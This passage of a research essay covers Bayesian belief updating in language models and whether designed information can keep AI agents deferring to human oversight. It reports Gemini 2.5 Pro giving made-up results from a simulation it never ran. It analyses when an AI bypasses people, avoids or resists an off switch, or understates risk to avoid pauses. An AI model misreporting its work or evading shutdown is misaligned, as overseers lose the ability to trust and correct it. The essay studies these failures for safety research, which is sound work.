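Reasoning made more difference than release year. With reasoning, the three 2026 models came close to the correct posterior in the simpler version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the Bayesian player. In one case, the correct probabilities of the two remaining proteins were 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning and the correct values with it. In Twenty Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes or answers that ran out of space because models often rechecked a correct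 result for thousands of tokens.

In the harder version of ProteinWorld, the posterior has no exact formula, and the practical way to find it is to simulate many random cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this method but, without a tool for running code, reported made-up results from a simulation it had not run. The table shows its posteriors in one such case.

| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Reference |
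|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Glycorectin | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Luminase | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The two zeros are especially harmful because no later evidence can raise a Bayesian's probability from zero. With code, no probability was off by more than 0.014, and the average error over all 40 runs was also close to zero. If the pause agent were always within 0.02 of the Bayesian posterior, the operator could aim for a belief of 0.52 and guarantee pauses on 38.5% of tasks.

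### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

An operator that can't rely on its agent to reason every time might train the rule into it. Qiu, Sha and colleagues did this with a flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user preferred. The user weighs departure time, duration, stops and price in one of 624 ways, which the model has to infer from the user's choices. Untrained models barely improved after the first round. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, they often relied on simple assumptions, for example that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

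Qiu and colleagues trained two versions of each of three small models. One version learned to reproduce the user's actual choices, and the other learned to reproduce the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule, including the program's mistakes. The table shows how often each version then picked the user's preferred option. Neither version was trained on hotels or shopping.

| Model | Training | Flights, round 1 | Flights, round 5 | Hotels | Web shopping |
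|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| | correct answers | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 36% | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| | correct answers | 48% | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 57% | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | none | 37% | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| | correct answers | 43% | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 55% | 68% | 59% | 69% |
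| Bayesian program | – | 58% | 81% | – | – |

The models learned more from the Bayesian program's guesses than from the correct answers. A correct answer in round 1 reflects information that nobody could have had yet, whereas a Bayesian guess shows what to conclude from little evidence.

The skill clearly transfers, but only to similar tasks, all of which involve inferring someone's fixed preferences from their choices. None requires the model to weigh a warning with a known false-alarm rate or interpret a message from a sender with its own interests. An operator would have to test separately whether the training helps with those.

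*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines what the training changed inside these models.

Of the three versions of Gemma compared, the one trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian program 84% of the time, and the one trained on correct answers did so 69% of the time. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version, which is useful to a sender that can't control the order in which its agent reads information.

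The researchers then trained simple readouts to recover each model's belief about the user from its internal activations, and fed that belief into the program's own decision rule. For the model trained on Bayesian guesses, the resulting recommendations matched the program's 86% of the time, barely more than the 84% for the model's own recommendations. That model was therefore already using its beliefs almost as well as possible, which is the sense of "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow" in the paper's full title. Most of its remaining errors seemed to come from the beliefs themselves. For the model trained on correct answers, the same procedure raised the match from 69% to 78%, so that model had useful information that it did not act on.

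Tsvilodub and colleagues also overwrote part of a model's belief, for example to make it represent a strong preference for cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, it should. The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 77% on this test, and the one trained on correct answers scored 52%, which is close to chance. Transplanting beliefs from the first model into the second raised its score only to 61%, so better beliefs explain only part of the gap.

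Even the better model would need a safety margin in the pause example. It differed from the Bayesian program most often when the program rated the options nearly equal, and the 25% policy puts the agent in that situation.

An operator might skip beliefs altogether and train the agent to take the right action. Sun and colleagues compared these approaches in Qwen3-8B. They measured how much worse the model's choices were than the best ones, as a percentage of the largest possible loss, and split the result in two:

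total loss = loss from acting perfectly on the stated belief + loss from not acting on it

The table shows how training changed these losses, in percentage points, when the model had to decide whether to issue hail warnings.

| Trained on | Loss from the stated belief | Total loss, decision asked for separately | Total loss, decision asked for after the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| beliefs | −12.5 | −2.4 | −11.1 |
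| decisions | −2.0 | −18.4 | −3.2 |
| both, in separate examples | −13.6 | −15.9 | −12.3 |
| a belief, then a matching decision | −13.6 | −0.8 | −12.2 |

Better beliefs barely improved decisions unless the model had just stated its belief. Training on decisions worked very well when the model decided immediately, but most of the gain disappeared when it stated a belief first. Only training on both, in separate examples, remained effective in both formats. The pattern also depends on the task. With tables of synthetic data, training on beliefs improved decisions more than training on decisions did. An operator that asks its agent for a probability before each task should therefore train and test the agent in that format.

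### Computing the belief outside the model

The operator could also have a program calculate the posterior and send it to the agent in place of a warning, such as "the probability that this task is risky is 0.5". BED-LLM, an earlier system for Twenty Questions, similarly asks the model only how likely a "yes" would be for one animal and one question, and ordinary code combines the answers. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt BED-LLM and found that three recent reasoning models did about as well without it. They still recommend keeping a written record of the current beliefs, so that the beliefs stay consistent between chats and people can inspect them.

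An external calculation removes arithmetic errors, but its result is another message that the agent has to interpret. A model that discounts what "someone said" may also discount a reported probability. Still, the agent's response to a single number is simpler to test. The operator can send it a range of probabilities in one fixed format and find the lowest one at which it reliably pauses. GPT-5.5 would probably do well on such a test, as long as its reasoning was on.

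A fixed program could also choose the action. Qiu and colleagues asked their models to rate the user's preferences on a five-point scale, then had a program pick the flight that best fitted the ratings. The program's picks were generally more accurate than the models' direct recommendations. This method works only where someone can write down the decision rule, which nobody had done for web shopping.

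In the pause example, the rule is easy to write. The agent states its probability of risk, and the program pauses the task if that probability is at least 0.5. The operator would still influence the agent through information, since warnings change the probability it states, but the operator would now control the threshold too. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.2, a Bayesian agent that never receives a warning pauses on every task. The operator could also connect the checker directly to the pause and ignore the agent's belief. That is no longer information design in Kamenica's sense, because it changes the rules of the game.

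This is probably the better solution for an action as easy to specify as a pause. Information design remains useful for choices that no program covers, such as how carefully the agent carries out a task. Also, if a program relies on the agent's stated beliefs, an agent that dislikes pauses has a reason to understate the risk.

### Will more capable agents be Bayesian anyway?

The operator may only have to wait. If more capable systems follow Bayes' rule more closely, the classical theory will eventually apply to them without special training. Developers have a reason to make models update this way, since the models that updated badly in ProteinWorld also did worse at identifying proteins.

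Good evidence supports part of this argument. Smolin and Wilder fitted their model of belief and choice on two subject areas and two ways of presenting the stakes, then used it to predict decisions in a third area with a third presentation. It explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation for the most capable language models, and much less for weaker ones. Sun and colleagues varied the penalties for the two errors and checked whether each model switched from one action to the other only once, as a Bayesian would. GPT-5.5 did so in every case with reasoning and in 82% to 90% of cases without it. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so in fewer than half of the harder cases. Size alone is a less reliable guide to predictability, since larger models did not weigh evidence from coin tosses more accurately.

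An agent can apply Bayes' rule very well and still act on something other than the beliefs it states. Yamin and colleagues tested whether models' choices shifted consistently towards the actions that suit an illness as the stated probability of that illness rose. They clearly did in nine of sixteen pairings of model and diagnosis task, and clearly did not in one. The models that passed these tests were not always the ones whose probabilities were most coherent with each other, so coherent probabilities are weak evidence about what drives an agent's choices. The tests also can't rule out that a sufficiently sophisticated agent is deliberately misreporting its beliefs, which would be harder to detect in a more capable agent.

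The agent may also apply Bayes' rule to the wrong likelihoods. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, models saw a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and had to judge a new case. The true probability depended only on how many features were present, but the researchers didn't tell the models this. With five features, GPT-5.5's loss was about 2% of the maximum even with reasoning. Almost all of that loss disappeared when the researchers instead scored its answers against the frequency among past cases with exactly the same features. GPT-5.5 had apparently reasoned well from a different assumption, so better arithmetic would not have helped.

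The false-alarm rate is the likelihood that matters most for the pause agent. Even a perfect Bayesian never pauses if it suspects that the rate is above the announced 25%, and a more capable agent may be quicker to suspect this. It is also better at finding information elsewhere. The 40% assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule, trusts the announced policy, and knows nothing else. Greater capability helps only with the first assumption and may undermine the other two. The results for Bayesian receivers with unknown outside information fit such an agent best, and there the operator could guarantee only the 20% that honest warnings achieve.

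Finally, a later fine-tune might undo whatever training or scale had achieved. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by teaching a model to update like a Bayesian, fine-tuning it for something else and then repeating the original test. The indirect evidence is not encouraging. The two trained versions of Gemma differed only in the answers they learned to give, yet the choices of one depended far less on its beliefs. In the hail task, training Qwen3-8B to state a belief and then act on it made its separately requested decisions match its stated beliefs 33 percentage points less often. An operator that relies on reasoning and code is less exposed, because it can give the same instructions and tools to the next version, but would still have to check that the new version uses them the same way.

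## Could designed information keep an AI deferring to people?

The pause agent asks for approval because it prefers not to do risky tasks without it. A more capable AI might also consider whether a person's decision is worth waiting for, which would depend on its beliefs about the plan and the person. An operator could then try to keep it deferring by choosing what it learns. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest model of how these beliefs affect whether an AI defers.

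### Why an uncertain AI waits

In the game, an AI has a plan that is worth U to a person. The AI doesn't know U, which may be negative. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. The AI wants whatever is best for the person.

Suppose the person knows U and blocks the plan exactly when U is negative. Waiting then pays U for good plans and 0 for bad ones. Acting at once pays the same for good plans but also causes the harm from bad ones, and switching off gives up the good ones. The advantage of waiting over the better of these two alternatives is

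Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] ).

An AI gains by waiting for a person's decision whenever it thinks its plan could be either good or bad, even if it is almost sure the plan is good. An AI that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and if it also thinks the person sometimes errs, it prefers to decide alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that an AI will defer to an imperfect person only if it has some uncertainty.

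The advantage of asking the user first can be very small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an assistant that is unsure how much its user would like an expensive hotel. If the value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking without asking is worth 10 on average and asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. In the second case, an assistant that misheard more than about 1.2% of answers would do better not to ask.

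For a simpler example, let the plan be worth +1 with probability q and −2 otherwise, and let the person make the wrong decision 10% of the time. The AI's expected payoffs are

- acting: q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2
- waiting: 0.9q − 0.1 × 2(1 − q) = 1.1q − 0.2
- switching off: 0.

Waiting is best if q is between about 0.18 and 0.95. Below that range the AI gives up the plan, and above it the AI acts alone.

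### Evidence that ends deference

Suppose the AI starts at q = 0.8 and then reads evidence that is twice as likely if the plan is good. A Bayesian's odds rise from 4 to 8, so its belief is 0.89 and it still waits. An AI that cubes the likelihood ratio, an extreme form of overreaction under Grether's rule, reaches odds of 4 × 2³ = 32. Its belief is 0.97, so it acts alone. After this evidence, one plan in nine is bad, and the AI carries out all of these bad plans, whereas the person would have stopped 90% of them.

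More generally, if the AI thinks that the person errs with probability e, and it counts the harm from a bad plan as L times the benefit of a good one, it waits rather than acts as long as

q / (1 − q) < L(1 − e) / e.

The table applies this to an AI that starts at 0.8. The AI follows Bayes' rule, e is 0.1 and L is 2, except where noted in a row.

| The AI | Waits up to a belief of | Strongest favourable evidence that leaves it waiting (likelihood ratio) |
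|---|---|---|
| as in the example | 0.947 | 4.5 |
| cubes likelihood ratios | 0.947 | 1.65 |
| thinks the person errs 20% of the time | 0.889 | 2 |
| thinks the person errs 1% of the time | 0.995 | 49.5 |
| counts the harm as 1 | 0.9 | 2.25 |
| counts the harm as 1 and cubes likelihood ratios | 0.9 | 1.31 |

An operator that knows only that the AI at most cubes likelihood ratios can therefore guarantee deference by never giving it favourable evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1.65. But the AI needs evidence to do its work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar trade-off for designers. Making an AI less certain than it should be strengthens its incentive to wait but lowers the value it can produce, and the loss is greater when the AI has more options to choose from.

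If the AI starts out too confident to defer, withholding information won't change that. Suppose only 3% of plans are bad and the AI knows this, so it starts with a belief of 0.97 that a plan is good and acts alone. A checker that flags every bad plan and 55% of good ones lowers that belief to just below 0.947 after a flag. A Bayesian AI then waits on 56% of plans, including all the bad ones. An AI that moves half as far as it should in log odds stays at 0.96 and ignores the flags. Deference can therefore fail when an AI overreacts to evidence for a plan or underreacts to a warning, so an operator that doesn't know which way its AI errs can't treat either kind of message as safe.

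*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) proves that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The operator therefore doesn't have to know everything the AI believes.

According to Neth, the theorem that free information never hurts applies only to an agent that is certain it will follow Bayes' rule. An agent that gives any probability to updating in some other way should refuse free information in some situations. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a capable AI would be right to have such doubts. These doubts matter most if the AI hears the person's opinion and then decides for itself. They matter less when the person's decision takes effect directly, as in the off-switch game, because the AI doesn't have to interpret it correctly.

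### A mistake in the AI's model

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an AI with a faulty model of what people want has no reason to obey them. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an AI tries to maximize a payoff that only the person knows.

In Carey's example, a safe option is worth 1. A risky option is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the AI calculates the risky option's value as either 2 or 54. The faulty AI takes the risky option whatever the person recommends, and does not shut down when instructed. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, which averages to a loss of 2.5 per game. Since the person can never gain more than 2, the game has a negative expected value whatever the person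 does.

Information design can't change the faulty AI's choice here, because the AI prefers the risky option at every belief that its model allows. Carey considers forcing the AI to obey shutdown instructions instead. The person can then get 0.9 on average by recommending the safe option and shutting down any AI that chooses the risky one. But the faulty AI avoids situations in which the shutdown switch works if it can. Offering the AI a large reward for shutting down makes working AIs shut down too. Offering a reward exactly equal to what the AI would otherwise have expected to gain works if avoiding the switch leaves the AI slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the AI slightly better off.

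One reply is that the AI should doubt its own model. In Carey's game, an AI would obey a shutdown instruction if it gave a 2% probability to a sign error and thought that a person would wrongly tell it to shut down at most 1% of the time. But the AI has to doubt the right part of its model, and Carey argues that a fully reliable AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is computationally infeasible. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed an AI that starts by following orders, checks whether its model predicts them, and keeps deferring if the model fails to. Carey answers that an AI unable to tell a good action from a bad one could predict every order perfectly and still choose the bad action once it stopped deferring.

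A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) points out that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. But people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong, so Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that keeps working when the rest of the AI is faulty.

### When the AI and the person know different things

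In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The person and the AI still want the same outcome, the person is rational, and the AI can ask without penalty.

In their main example, an AI helps a person delete files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the AI knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

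| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. So even an AI that shares a rational person's goals may bypass that person.

It is optimal for the AI always to wait if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to wait if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues show by counterexample that giving the person more information does not always make the AI defer more, and neither does giving the AI less.

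In one example, the operating system has three versions. When the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI waits with both types of code. When the person sees the whole number, the AI runs one type without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. In another example, an assistant that can tell whether a program has few, some or many bugs waits when there are few or some. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few.

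Letting the AI communicate can also make it defer less. In a third game, the AI can observe one of three things. If it can't report which one it saw, it always waits. If it has two messages, it may wait arbitrarily rarely, because it reports two of the observations and acts alone on the third. With three messages it can report every observation, so it can again wait in every case. An operator that adds a brief status field to its AI's requests for approval could therefore get fewer requests, while a full report would avoid the problem.

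In these games the AI stops deferring only when this raises the payoff that both sides want. Garber and colleagues argue that the loss of deference could still be harmful, because the payoff in the model may leave out some of what the person cares about. They leave open how often such examples arise in practice.

Freedman and Gleave point out that deference weakens further if asking carries a penalty. The Bayesian at 0.89 gains only 0.11 by waiting, so it would act alone if the penalty were 0.12 per question. They suggest that nearly deferential behaviour may still protect people from the worst outcomes. This is plausible if the AI's model is right, because it would then skip the question only when it expects to lose little.

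### Learning the answer elsewhere

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds only if the person is the only source of information about the plan's value. Otherwise, the AI might disable its switch, learn the plan's value somewhere else and then decide. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a related objection from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organization, to the approach of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. MIRI argued that once an AI has learned all it can about what people want, it has no more reason to defer to them.

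In the worked example, another source can stop the AI from asking the person even if that source is imperfect. Suppose the AI starts with a probability of 0.8 and finds a source that is right 95% of the time. A favourable report raises its odds from 4 to 76, so it acts alone. An unfavourable one lowers them to 0.21, so it gives up the plan without asking. If the source is right only 80% of the time, the odds become 16 or 1, and the AI asks the person in both cases.

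An operator can't guarantee deference by controlling its own messages if it can't rule out the AI having better sources. Similarly, when the pause agent might learn anything elsewhere, the operator couldn't guarantee more than honest warnings achieve. This may do little harm if the AI has learned what people want, but an AI with Carey's kind of error is dangerous because it can take in all the available evidence and become confident in the wrong conclusion.

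### Believing the operator

All of the operator's policies also require the AI to believe what the operator tells it about them. If the AI has doubts, it may ignore even honest warnings. Suppose the operator truthfully announces that its checker never gives false alarms, but the pause agent suspects that the checker warns about every task. The agent then pauses when warned only if it is at least 75% sure of the announcement. If it is 90% sure of what the operator announces, the operator can announce and use a false-alarm rate of one in six on safe tasks, and the agent pauses on a third of all tasks.

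AI models have good reasons to doubt what people tell them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) points out that developers routinely test models in invented situations and select everything models see in training. Users can pretend to be the developer, and no law forbids defrauding an AI. The draft builds on Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, in which Lukas Finnveden suggests that developers should never deceive models about offers of cooperation, reserve a piece of text for marking honest statements only, and compensate models that lose out by helping developers.

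Forethought develops the second idea in the most detail. The developer promises not to lie in text between a pair of "honesty tags", trains its models to recognize the tags and filters the tags out of users' messages. It logs every authorized use, and a compliance officer reviews the log and publishes a report each quarter. A model can't easily verify any of this. Finnveden knows of no cryptographic signature that a language model could check without outside tools, and the developer could tamper with those tools. Both documents rely instead on public commitments. If people discuss a commitment widely, the discussion ends up in later models' training data, and a capable model may judge that the developer could not have faked all of that discussion.

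These proposals are untested, but they would suit an operator that wants to announce a signaling policy. A policy with false alarms needn't be deceptive if the receiver knows the rate. But the sentence "this task is risky" is false whenever the alarm is false, so it could not appear between honesty tags. The operator could instead write "the checker has flagged this task" and put the true false-alarm rate between the tags. Finnveden similarly distinguishes deceiving a model from leaving it uncertain by telling it that some of what it has read on a topic is false, without saying which parts.

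A lie could work better in the short run. If the operator told the AI in the off-switch example that people err only 1% of the time, even the AI that cubes likelihood ratios would keep waiting at a belief of 0.97. But an AI that sees how the decisions turn out would soon notice. Five errors in 50 decisions are about 1,400 times as likely if the error rate is 10% as if it is 1%. The AI would then have reason to doubt the operator's other figures, including the checker's false-alarm rate. If reviewers really erred only 1% of the time, the operator would get the same deference without this risk.

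Past deception may also affect later models, since they can read about it. Finnveden advises against repeating an experiment in which researchers offered a model a deal for confessing to hidden goals but did not follow through when it confessed. In a later experiment, Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment and kept the main promises, which Finnveden considers a good precedent.

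Being honest with models has a drawback, because developers learn a lot from tests in which the model believes something false. Forethought's draft allows most such tests but rules out false offers of cooperation to models that don't know about the policy. It makes an exception for models that must withstand every possible input. The developer may test these models with false statements between the tags, but must train them not to trust the tags. Finnveden notes that a developer may therefore have to choose between testing a model against every possible input and being able to communicate credibly with it.

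An operator might fine-tune a belief into the AI instead of sending it messages. Finnveden would allow this for true beliefs and apply the usual limits to false ones. Forethought tentatively agrees about false beliefs but is unsure, because a model may not be able to reason about an implanted belief or its origin as it could with a statement it had read.

### Unknown goals

An AI's actions depend on its goals as well as its beliefs, and the off-switch game assumes that the AI wants what is best for the person. Suppose the AI instead gets a reward of 1 whenever the plan goes ahead, good or bad. It gets 1 by acting but at most 0.9 on average by waiting, because the person wrongly blocks a tenth of even the good plans, so it never waits, whatever it believes about the plan.

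*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents a more general theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that have consistent preferences and care only about what happens, not about whether someone has tampered with the shutdown button. Such an agent prevents shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and causes its own shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is pressed. A message that makes shutdown look more attractive could therefore make an agent that resists shutdown seek it instead.

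An operator who knows the AI's goals only roughly has to plan for the least cautious goals it might have. An AI that counts the harm from a bad plan as half the benefit of a good one waits until the odds that the plan is good exceed 4.5. If the odds start at 4, very little favourable evidence is enough to make it act alone. If it counts the harm as less than 4/9 of the benefit, it acts alone from the start.

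Another approach is to make deference one of the AI's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and, last, doing its task. Nayebi proves that such an AI defers even in the partially observable game, because no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two other approaches that don't depend on keeping the AI uncertain about its objective. Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between longer and shorter lives, and Paul Christiano has argued that training which rewards deference could make it stable.

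An operator wouldn't have to withhold favourable evidence from an AI like this or persuade it that its reviewers are reliable. The developer would still have to specify or train the deference goal correctly, and Carey's objection applies there too. A sign error in the top-ranked goal would make avoiding human control the AI's first priority.
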